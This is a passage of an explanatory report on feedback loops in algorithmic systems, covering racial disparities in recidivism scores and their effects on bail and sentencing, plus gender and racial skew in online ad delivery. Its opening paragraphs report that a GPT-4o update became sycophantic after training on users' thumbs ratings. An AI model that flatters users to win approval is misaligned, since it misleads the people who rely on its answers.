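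The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B tests also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to detecting an overly agreeable model. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy.

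OpenAI did not report that the model treated some groups worse than others, so this was not a fairness case. It also isn't clear evidence of a complete feedback loop. Users' reactions to earlier answers influenced a later model, but OpenAI withdrew that model before describing any further training on users' ratings of it.

OpenAI began rolling out its GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. The problem surfaced quickly because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and anyone could notice the flattery in a single conversation. A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, sees only one decision, which may look reasonable, and can't tell from it whether the bank is rejecting more people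 like them than it did a year ago.

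## What does the evidence on recidivism scores show?

Court records often contain the score a judge saw, the judge's decision and any later arrests. Using thousands of these records, researchers have found patterns that no single defendant could notice, including racial disparities in the scores, effects of scores on bail and sentences, and effects of detention and prison on people's later lives. But these findings come from different places and tools, so they are better evidence for individual links in a feedback loop than for a whole loop.

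### Error rates in Broward County

The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived in jail, and the software rated their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* notes that Northpointe, which made the tool, kept the calculations secret but disclosed that the 137 questions covered education and employment.

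In 2016, ProPublica's reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are the results for Black and white defendants, with the percentages rounded:

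| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

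ProPublica's original article illustrated the two kinds of error with two people arrested for petty theft. One had four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 and did not reoffend. The other had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, scored 3 and went on to commit grand theft.

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, arguing that COMPAS predicted recidivism accurately regardless of race (Humerick, 2020, *Reprogramming Fairness*). The title of its reply, listed in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessments*, refers to "predictive parity", which means that people with the same risk label reoffend at the same rate in every group. The last row of the table roughly supports this, since 63% and 59% are close.

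Both sides could be right because their measures are mathematically connected. Let *r* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its higher-scoring members who reoffend, and *f* its false negative rate. Then:

false positive rate = *r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *f*)

This gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45% for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23% for white defendants. If white defendants had had the same *v* and *f* as Black defendants, their rate would have risen only to about 27%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in *r*, the recorded reoffending rate, which depends on whom the police arrest as well as on how people behave.

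Barenstein later found that ProPublica had applied the two-year cutoff incorrectly in these data, but the mistake doesn't affect the false positive rates. Everyone wrongly kept in the data had reoffended, so the mistake inflated *r* and *v* but didn't change the group of people who did not reoffend, from which false positive rates are calculated.

ProPublica also compared defendants of the same sex with similar ages, prior offences and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) shows that Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average when they were scored, and that the chance of a new charge falls with age. Because ProPublica's comparison used only three broad age bands, some of the 45% difference may still reflect age.

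Studies of other tools had already reported similar disparities. ProPublica cites a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, in which the Level of Service Inventory-Revised wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. In a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders, which ProPublica also cites, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp found higher average scores for Black offenders but concluded that bias was not the cause.

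The Broward analysis establishes a disparity but doesn't show a loop, because it covers one score per person and one follow-up. ProPublica did not compare the county's decisions with those from before COMPAS, so the data cannot show whether the scores changed anyone's treatment. The reporters also did not look at anyone's next score. The scores may have affected the reoffending rates, since they were available when judges decided whom to release. A loop through retraining is less likely because, as *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) points out, Northpointe did not train COMPAS specifically for Broward County.

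*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) returns to the same data and sets out a test of whether Black and white defendants in the same score group reoffend at different speeds. If they do, something other than the score must contribute to the difference. ProPublica had already found that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category. Policing, unemployment or an earlier sentence could each produce such a gap, but of these, only an earlier sentence that a score had influenced would be part of a feedback loop.

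### Do scores change what judges decide?

Virginia has some of the most detailed evidence on how scores affect judges' decisions. In July 2002, the state introduced a points score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If someone scores below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommends an alternative, such as probation or a shorter jail sentence, but the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

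In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it. This method, called regression discontinuity, works if the two groups are alike in everything except the recommendation. They found no jump at the cutoff in age, race, sex, recent convictions or the sentence recommended by the guidelines. But people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The score also affected sentences far from the cutoff. After it was introduced, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

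Judges still used a lot of discretion. They granted an alternative to only 44% of the people for whom the tool recommended one, and they were more lenient with defendants under 23 than the scores suggested. One Virginia judge, whom Stevenson and Doleac quote from other research, said, "I also don't go to psychics". The effect at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and usually indistinguishable from zero after that. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool did not reduce incarceration or detectably improve public safety.

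A tool's design doesn't reliably predict the direction of its effect. Virginia also has a risk score for sex offenders. A high score raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence, and no score lowers the recommendation. Yet after Virginia introduced the score, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended.

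A change in Kentucky law let researchers test this idea about blame. Judges there could already see whether each defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the law began recommending that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation did not cover. Decisions to set no money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%.

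The formula was the same before and after the law, so better predictions can't explain the change. However, the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, and some had not done so before. Albright (2025) estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased such decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff. This fits the theory that judges worry less about a mistake when the legislature has recommended the decision.

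On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, went from having no research-based risk scores to scoring more than 75% of defendants. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared defendants booked just before and just after that date. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. An earlier version (Sloan and colleagues, 2018) found that poor defendants appeared to account for the results, which makes sense because they are the people who can't pay bail.

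The evidence on COMPAS itself comes from sentencing in Broward County, where Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than 10,000 court records from before and after the county adopted the tool, in *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*. After adoption, people with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than similar people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely to be. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants. This evidence is weaker than the Virginia study's because other changes in the county over the same period could have affected sentences, and Bahl and colleagues describe their results as potential associations.

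So it is fairly clear that scores can change decisions, but the effect varies from place to place and may fade. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found another reason to expect variation: the judges used the scores strategically, to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. A feedback loop that depends on such judges would weaken whenever they ignored the scores, even if the software kept producing them.

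### What do detention and prison change?

If a score does lead to harsher treatment, that treatment can affect the person's next score by changing their behaviour, their circumstances or just their record, and the evidence differs for each.

The clearest evidence that harsher treatment can lead to more crime involves a score meant to predict misconduct in prison, not crime after release. US federal prisons give each new prisoner points for factors such as the seriousness of the offence and their prior record. The total largely determines whether the person goes to a minimum-security prison or a stricter one. Chen and Shapiro (2002), in *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, followed 950 people for three years after they left federal prison in the first half of 1987.

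Rearrest rates were 38% for people from minimum security and 55% for people from low security, the next level up. Low-security prisons receive people with worse records, which could explain this difference, so Chen and Shapiro looked for a jump in rearrests at the score cutoff between the two levels. They estimated that being above the cutoff doubled the chance that someone not yet rearrested would be rearrested on a given day. The effect was larger among people who had served at least a year. It did not appear among 216 prisoners in special medical facilities, who had scores but did not live with the general prison population. This suggests that prison conditions caused the jump, rather than some hidden difference between people with higher and lower scores.

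The study follows people from their score through their treatment to their later arrests, so it covers more of a feedback loop than most studies do. But the sample is small and old, and the study found no significant effect at the stricter cutoffs. Chen and Shapiro call their estimates imprecise in the published version, *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (2007), and conclude more cautiously that harsher conditions do not reduce later crime and may increase it.

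Virginia's results suggest the opposite. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the cutoff, who received harsher sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven years. Because these periods start at sentencing instead of release, they include time in prison, when people have little opportunity to offend in the community. The size of the effect is hard to take literally, since only about 6 in 100 more people went to jail or prison. Longer sentences for the others may explain part of it. When the researchers counted new convictions instead of charges, the difference was not statistically significant.

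Most of the wider research on imprisonment after conviction finds that it has little effect on reoffending. A smaller number of studies find that it reduces reoffending, mainly in places that emphasise rehabilitation, or increases it, mainly in places that do not. Results on detention before trial are more consistent, and most studies find that it increases later offending. A claim that recidivism scores create a feedback loop therefore has to specify which decision the score affects. A bail score could more plausibly make its own predictions come true by changing defendants' behaviour than a sentencing score could.

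Pretrial detention can change a defendant's criminal record even if it does not change their behaviour. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the near-random assignment of defendants to strict and lenient bail judges, and combined court records with tax records. They found that detention significantly increased the chance of conviction, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. It also reduced formal employment but had no net effect on future crime. The working paper, Dobbie and colleagues (2016), also reports that detention reduced crime and missed court dates before trial, and describes the evidence on employment as only suggestive.

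Dobbie and colleagues attribute these results to plea bargaining. Someone in jail is in a weak position to negotiate, and the resulting conviction makes it harder to get a job. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A guilty plea can look attractive when the alternative is to wait that long.

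### How a conviction raises the next score

The next question is whether later scores use the records that detention and prison change. For the tools in three of these studies, they do:

| Tool | Counts past convictions | Counts past incarceration | Counts employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, nonviolent offences, 2002–2013 | yes | yes | yes |
| Kentucky, before trial, 2011–2013 | yes | no | only through "means of support" |
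| Travis County, before trial, from 2013 | no | yes | yes |

Kentucky's formula is simple enough to show how this works. Each answer adds points, and a total of 14 or more is high risk. Take an invented defendant who has a misdemeanour case pending when the police arrest them for something else. They can't pay bail and plead guilty to the first charge while in jail. If they had been free, the prosecutor would have dropped it. Some time later, the police arrest them again while the second case is still pending. These are the two possible scores at that point, using the points that McKay lists:

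| | First charge dropped | Guilty plea to first charge |
|---|---|---|
| Another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **14** |
| Risk level | moderate | high |
| Recommendation after June 2011 | no money bail | none |

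The person behaved the same way in both columns. Detention led to the conviction, and the conviction meant they were no longer recommended for release without money bail. If they had also lost their job or home because of detention, they could have gained up to 3 more points, even from a lower starting score.

After the law changed, defendants just below the cutoff were almost 14 percentage points more likely than those just above it to avoid money bail. Not all of this difference comes from the tool, because people just above the cutoff also had more felony convictions. Judges considered criminal records long before risk scores existed, and a judge without a score might also be harsher towards someone with a new conviction. The tool contributes to the loop only through the extra harshness that its score adds.

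In Virginia, someone could leave prison less likely to offend and still get a higher score at the next sentencing. Prison seems to have reduced new felony charges there, which would tend to lower later scores, but it also added an incarceration to the person's record, which could raise them. Five or more past incarcerations added nine points to the score, compared with 13 for being under 30.

Refitting the formula to new data can also create a feedback loop, but this happens slowly with the simple points systems that most courts use. Virginia based its score on a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and kept it for 11 years, apart from raising the cutoff by three points in 2004. Kentucky used its formula from March 2011 to July 2013. By contrast, an individual's record can change as soon as a case ends.

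Virginia's 2013 revision provides a small test of the employment route. It dropped employment and marital status, so losing a job could no longer directly raise a person's score. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed incarceration, sentences, racial disparities or reoffending. The employment route may never have mattered much, or judges may hardly have been using the score by then, in which case changing its inputs would make little difference.

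### Do the effects differ by race?

The scores differ by race in Virginia and Kentucky. Among Virginia defendants with the same guideline sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be classified as low risk. Past incarceration and employment contributed most to the racial gap in scores. A sentence can change both, which makes a feedback loop more plausible.

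Although the tool gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that it changed racial disparities in sentencing across Virginia. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 12% increase in sentence length for Black defendants relative to white defendants. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so following the tool did not necessarily widen the disparity.

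In the half of courts where judges responded most to the cutoff, however, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants after the tool arrived. The chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, although the evidence for that was weaker. The gap grew partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score if the defendant was white. Stevenson and Doleac treat this as a warning sign but hesitate to generalise from it, since these judges may be unusual in other ways.

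In Kentucky, the difference arose between people with the *same* score. Before the recommendations, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail. Albright (2024) found that the recommendations increased that chance by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Most of the difference came from variation between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. This result is no longer in the abstract of the 2025 version, but Megan Stevenson had already found in 2018, in the first study of the Kentucky law, that uneven responses across places can widen racial gaps.

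Black defendants in Kentucky still received more lenient bail than before. In Broward County, confinement likewise fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. A loop could therefore increase inequality by helping one group more than the other. Fewer white defendants would wait for trial in jail, so fewer would plead guilty, and their next scores would fall further than those of Black defendants.

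A rough calculation suggests that this particular loop would be slow. The average score in Kentucky was 6.4 for Black defendants and 5.3 for white defendants. Suppose that every ten additional decisions to set no money bail prevent one misdemeanour conviction, and that each conviction would have added 2 points to the next score. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the recommendations would then lower the next average score by 0.035 points for white people and 0.019 points for Black people:

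white: 0.175 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.035

Black: 0.094 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.019

The gap would grow by 0.016 points, or about 1.5% of its current size, each time the same people came back to court. Even that is probably too high, because the formula adds the 2 points only once, however many misdemeanour convictions someone has. The rate of one conviction in ten is invented, and the calculation leaves out lost jobs, lost homes and felony convictions. But it shows why a loop through misdemeanour records is unlikely to be visible in a few years of court data.

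### How much of the cycle have these studies followed?

Stevenson and Doleac's study and Chen and Shapiro's both trace the effect of a score through the resulting treatment to later offending, but neither measures the next score. Albright, Sloan and colleagues, and Bahl and colleagues mainly study how scores or recommendations affect decisions, although Sloan and colleagues also measured new crimes before trial. Dobbie and colleagues study the effects of detention, regardless of why the judge ordered it. Combining their results gives a plausible feedback loop for bail, but the results come from different courts, and the size of an effect in one court may not apply in another.

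Virginia's records might allow a more direct test. The state's sentencing commission keeps a database of every felony sentence since 1995, including the risk scores. A researcher could take people who were just above or below the cutoff at one sentencing and compare their scores at the next. If those who had been just above it had higher scores the next time, and their harsher sentences were the reason, that would be a feedback loop.

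Only people convicted of another eligible offence get a second score. If prison prevents some people from offending again, the people on each side of the cutoff who return to court will no longer be comparable. The researcher could avoid part of this problem by calculating everyone's points from their records a few years later, whether or not they had returned to court. That would still require employment data, which criminal records don't contain.

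The studies also came long after the decisions they examine, and for most of that time the outcomes already existed. Chen and Shapiro's three-year follow-up ended in 1990, 12 years before their first draft. In Virginia, by mid-2011, seven years had passed since the last sentences in the reoffending analysis, but the paper appeared in 2019.

| Score | First use, or start of the period studied | First report of the finding | Delay | Finding | What it covers |
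|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal prison security score | people released from January 1987 | September 2002 | 15 years | low instead of minimum security doubled the daily rate of rearrest | score to treatment to reoffending |
| Virginia, nonviolent offences | July 2002 | December 2019 | 17 years | harsher sentences above the cutoff, with fewer new felony charges | score to treatment to reoffending |
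| Kentucky bail recommendations | June 2011 (risk scores since 1976) | 2018, with a fuller analysis in 2024 | 7 years | wider racial gap in bail decisions | score to treatment |
| Travis County pretrial score | January 2013 | November 2018 | almost 6 years | less pretrial detention, for about two months according to the 2025 version | score to treatment, and new crimes before trial |
| COMPAS in Broward County | scores from 2013 and 2014 | 2016 | 2 to 3 years | false positive rates of 45% for Black and 23% for white defendants | disparity only |

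## What does the evidence on online advertising show?

A feedback loop in online advertising could repeat many times during a single campaign, but outside researchers can rarely observe it. Most have relied on the ads that appeared on a screen or on the summary figures that platforms give advertisers. These sources show who saw an ad, but seldom how one day's clicks changed the next day's audience.

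### How a platform chooses who sees an ad

An employer who advertises a job on Facebook writes the ad, chooses a target audience and sets a budget. Facebook then chooses which members of that audience see the ad. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe an auction that the platform holds every time it has space to show someone an ad. The whole process has four steps:

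1. **Targeting.** The advertiser decides who may see the ad, such as all adults in the United States.
2. **Predicted response.** The platform estimates how likely a particular user is to click on each ad that could appear.
3. **Auction.** The platform shows the ad with the highest total value, which combines the advertiser's bid, the predicted response and the ad's quality. An ad with a low bid can win if the platform expects the user to click on it.
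4. **Updating.** The platform records whether the user clicked and uses such records to predict later responses.

Delivery skew occurs when an ad reaches some groups more than others, though the advertiser did not ask for this. Even a small difference in predicted click rates can cause a large skew. Suppose an employer offers $2 per click, and the platform predicts that 1% of men and 0.8% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth an average of 2 cents to the platform for each man and 1.6 cents for each woman. If the best rival ad is worth 1.8 cents for everyone, the employer's ad wins every auction for men and none for women.

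A feedback loop could form when the platform updates its estimates, but its effect depends on how the platform uses the clicks. If it estimates a separate click rate for each group, showing the ad to fewer women does not lower the share of women who click. But if the 0.8% estimate for women was too low, the platform gets no data to correct it, because no women see the ad. This is another instance of the selective labels problem, and it makes the skew persist without growing.

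The skew can grow if the platform relies on the *number* of clicks, for instance by showing the ad to people who resemble those who clicked before. Suppose men's share of each audience equals their share of the previous round's clicks. If men click 10% more often than women, the odds that a viewer is a man rise by 10% each round, as in the urn model of policing. An audience that starts evenly split is 72% male after ten rounds. Platforms don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which of these rules is closer to the one they use.

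### Arrest ads next to people's names

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an ad asking whether she had been arrested. Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, she then searched for 2,184 full names, once each on Google and on the news site Reuters, which carried ads from Google (Sweeney, 2013, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*). Each first name was one that parents had given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies.

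The ads that suggested an arrest came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records. They appeared whether or not the company's database had an arrest record for the name.

| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, ads with the word "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
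| Instant Checkmate ads on Google | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, ads suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

Elsewhere, the paper counts 544 "arrest" ads on Reuters instead of 599. The lower count apparently leaves out one version of the ad, which appeared 55 times.

Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. She suggested a feedback loop as one possible explanation. Google let advertisers supply several versions of an ad, gave each an equal chance at first, and then favoured the versions that attracted more clicks. If people clicked on the arrest version more often after searching for a Black-identifying name, Google would show it more often for such names. The clicks would come from searchers, such as employers checking job applicants, and the harm would fall on the people they searched for.

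As a hypothetical example, suppose an ad has two versions, the arrest version gets 20% more clicks per view for Black-identifying names, and Google shows each version in proportion to its share of the previous round's clicks. The arrest version's share would rise from 50% to 59% after two rounds and 86% after ten. The 60% that Sweeney found on Reuters could have been an early stage of such a loop, or equally the lasting result of a choice the company made at the start. She searched each name once per site and had no click records, so her data establish a disparity but cannot distinguish between these explanations.

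### Ads for high-paid jobs

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used randomisation to get closer to identifying a cause. Their program, AdFisher, ran 1,000 separate browser instances as simulated users. It randomly set half to male and half to female on Google's Ad Settings page. All 1,000 then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected ads from the Times of India site.

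In May 2014, male users saw a career coaching service's ads for executive jobs paying "$200k+" 1,852 times, while female users saw them 318 times. The most common version reached 402 of the 500 male users and 60 of the 500 female users. Because AdFisher assigned gender at random and the users otherwise behaved identically, the gender setting almost certainly caused the difference in ads.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, these ads appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to male users, but the overall difference between the two groups' ads was no longer statistically significant. The skew may have faded because Google had learned something or because the coaching service had cut its budget. AdFisher never clicked on ads, to avoid costing advertisers money, so its male and female users could not produce the difference in clicks that would drive a feedback loop. The experiment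 therefore establishes only one part of such a loop, the effect of a gender setting on the ads a user sees.

Four years later, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, considered who could have caused the difference. Google might have programmed its system to favour men for this ad. The coaching service might have targeted men, which Google's tools allowed. Rival advertisers might have outbid the service to reach women, a possibility Google itself raised. Or Google's system might have learned from other users that men were more likely to click.

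The coaching service denied targeting men and said it had sought people over 45 with high pay and executive experience, a group in which men are overrepresented. But the simulated users all had the same browsing history, which gave Google no reason to infer different ages or incomes. Datta and colleagues point out that Google could still have applied patterns it had found among real men and women.

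Of these explanations, learning from other users' clicks comes closest to a feedback loop. Men hold most executive jobs, so they may be more likely to click on ads for these jobs, and the platform may then show women fewer of those ads. Without data from inside Google, the follow-up could not determine whether this had happened.

### The price of women's attention

Ad delivery can be skewed even if a platform doesn't predict which sex will respond. Lambrecht and Tucker (2016), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, analysed a field test in 191 countries of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). The advertiser asked for the ad to be shown to both men and women. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, it reached 20% more men than women, with a larger gap among people at the start of their careers.

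Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this to price. Other advertisers compete hard for young women, so a system designed to get the most views for the money shows the ad to men instead. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* explains that women's attention is more expensive because they generally make more of a household's buying decisions. Low interest among women is a poor explanation, since Ali and colleagues note that women who saw the ads clicked on them more often than men did.

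Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation on Facebook by running the same ad for the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. At very low budgets, more than 55% of the people who saw the ad were men, while at high budgets fewer than 45% were. An advertiser with a small budget loses more of the expensive auctions, so women make up a smaller share of the people who see its ad.

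This is good evidence that price can skew ad delivery without any feedback from the ad's own clicks. For instance, if other advertisers had outbid the coaching service for women in the Google experiment, the skew would have appeared even if men and women had responded to its ads identically.

### Predictions from an ad's content

Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, to find out whether Facebook also predicted who would respond. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the images. When the ads contained only web links, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male.

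The skew appeared from the start of delivery, before users had much chance to respond. In another test, the researchers ran the two ads for 6 hours and 32 minutes and then swapped their images. Within an hour, the audiences had almost completely switched, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

The researchers then took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that software could tell them apart but users saw only a white square. Every ad had the same text and link. When the ads targeted all US adults, men made up about 60% of the people who saw the "masculine" squares and about 45% of those who saw the "feminine" ones. Because viewers could not have reacted differently to squares that looked the same, Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose an audience.

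So clicks on a new ad do not explain its early skew, but clicks on earlier ads might, because a system that associates certain pictures with men has probably learned this from how users responded in the past. A feedback loop could therefore run from one campaign to the next, with each campaign's skewed audience supplying data for later predictions. Ali and colleagues' experiments lasted hours or a day, long enough to reveal the prediction but too short to show whether new clicks strengthen it.

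They found the same kind of skew in job ads. They advertised 11 kinds of job for 24 hours each, using five images per job. The ads for lumberjacks reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white, while the ads for janitors reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. Some of the most skewed individual ads were one for supermarket cashiers, whose audience was 85% female, and one for taxi drivers, whose audience was 75% Black.

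Facebook did not report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They used North Carolina voter records to build a target audience with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, then checked where each ad was shown. About 10% of views came from outside these areas, but the share was similar for every ad, so it can't explain why ads for different jobs reached different audiences. Competition from other advertisers can't explain it either, because all the job ads were competing for the same people at the same time. Ali and colleagues caution that other ads for the same jobs might reach different audiences.

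### Differences in qualifications

A platform could argue that some of this skew reflects qualifications. If more men than women have logging experience, an ad for lumberjack jobs might reach more men because the system is showing it to qualified people. Comparing it with an ad for janitor jobs can't rule this out, since the two jobs need different skills.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compared ads for similar jobs at companies whose workforces had different gender mixes, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and for Instacart. The jobs in each pair required about the same qualifications, so qualifications could not explain a difference in who saw the two ads. Facebook still skewed delivery of the ads towards the sex that was more common at each company, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

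This makes qualifications a weak explanation for the Facebook results. It is also what one would expect if Facebook's predictions reflected existing employment patterns, but the audit did not test whether delivering the ads strengthened those patterns.

In February 2025, the Dutch equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, found that Meta, which owns Facebook, discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads. France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion later that year. Both cases drew on test ads run by the campaign group Global Witness. Neither finding depended on proof of a feedback loop, because a difference in who sees job ads can be unlawful whatever caused it.

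### Learning at different speeds

*Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2024) returns to Sweeney's question and provides the closest look at how an ad's delivery changes with its own data. Lambrecht and Tucker placed the ads themselves, so they could see figures that Sweeney could not.

They combined 62 of Sweeney's first names with 14 common last names and removed three names belonging to famous people, leaving 865 full names. They set up a separate Google campaign for each name, which could show an ad when someone searched for it. They kept the campaigns separate to prevent the kind of interference that can spoil an A/B test. The ad was a harmless one offering information about federal government jobs. Every campaign had the same text, landing page and maximum bid of $10 per click, and ran for the same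 six weeks in 2019.

| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Usual monthly searches per full name | 4,618 | 13,011 |
| Average views of the ad per campaign | 13 | 88 |
| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Campaigns for which Google reported a quality score | 74% | 95% |
| Campaigns still eligible to appear after six weeks | 22% | 11% |

The last row seems to conflict with the second. Ads for white names had many more views in total, but at the end of the six weeks, Google was more likely to still show the ad when someone searched for a Black name than for a white one.

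The quality score explains how both can be true. Google uses it to estimate how useful an ad is, based partly on how likely people are to click. Google needs some views before it can score an ad. Campaigns with a score had an average of 60 views, compared with 0.1 for those without. Hardly anyone clicked on this ad, so every score was low, and in 54.5% of cases it was the lowest possible. Google then usually stopped showing the ad. People search for individual white names more often, so the ads for those names got their low scores sooner.

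Click rates were nearly the same for the two groups of names, which rules out differences in how searchers responded. But search volume accounts for much of the gap. Black names were 11 percentage points more likely to have an eligible ad. After Lambrecht and Tucker adjusted for the number of views and the usual number of searches, the difference fell to 4.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Among names with about 550 searches a month, the difference was 3.3 points, also not significant.

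Price may play a larger role than the small one Lambrecht and Tucker describe. Google estimated that an advertiser needed to bid $12.15 to appear on the first page for a white name, compared with $11.21 for a Black name. In a comparison that already accounted for views, adjusting for this price reduced the gap in eligibility from 10.3 points to 6.5, or by more than a third. Also adjusting for search volume reduced the gap to 2.8 points, which supports slower learning as an important cause alongside price.

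There were no views for 108 of the Black-name campaigns and 16 of the white-name ones. An ad that never appears can remain eligible because nobody has searched for the name. Excluding these campaigns narrows the gap, but 19% of the ads for Black names are still eligible, compared with 11% for white names.

A second experiment placed an ad on searches about religious discrimination. The ad led to a government website on employment law, so seeing it could be useful. After one day, it had 20 views from searches about discrimination against Muslims and 18 from searches about discrimination against Jews. Google gave both campaigns low quality scores and stopped showing the ad for those searches. Campaigns for nine other denominations had no more than two views each, and none had received a low score. A broader campaign for the word "Christian" had 25 views and a higher click rate, and it stayed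 eligible.

Here, faster learning was a disadvantage for the people who searched most often, because they lost a potentially helpful ad first. But the experiment recorded only 66 views and three clicks, so one more click could have changed a campaign's score. It is useful mainly as evidence that Google can reject an ad after very few views.

### A gap that fades and a gap that grows

The names experiment involves a complete feedback loop. Google shows an ad, searchers mostly ignore it, and the record of their responses leads Google to stop showing it. This is a balancing loop, because it removes an ad that performs badly. The disparity arises because the loop works faster for common names than for rare ones.

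An invented example shows how this differs from the reinforcing loop that Sweeney suggested. Suppose a platform drops 30% of the remaining bad ads for common names each week, but only 10% for rare names. In Sweeney's loop, suppose the arrest version of an ad starts with a 50% chance of being shown for both Black and white names. That chance stays the same for white names, but the odds rise by 20% a week for Black names.

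| Week | Bad ads still running, common names | Bad ads still running, rare names | Gap from slower learning | Gap from the reinforcing loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 39 points | 13 points |
| 6 | 12% | 53% | 41 points | 25 points |
| 12 | 1% | 28% | 27 points | 40 points |
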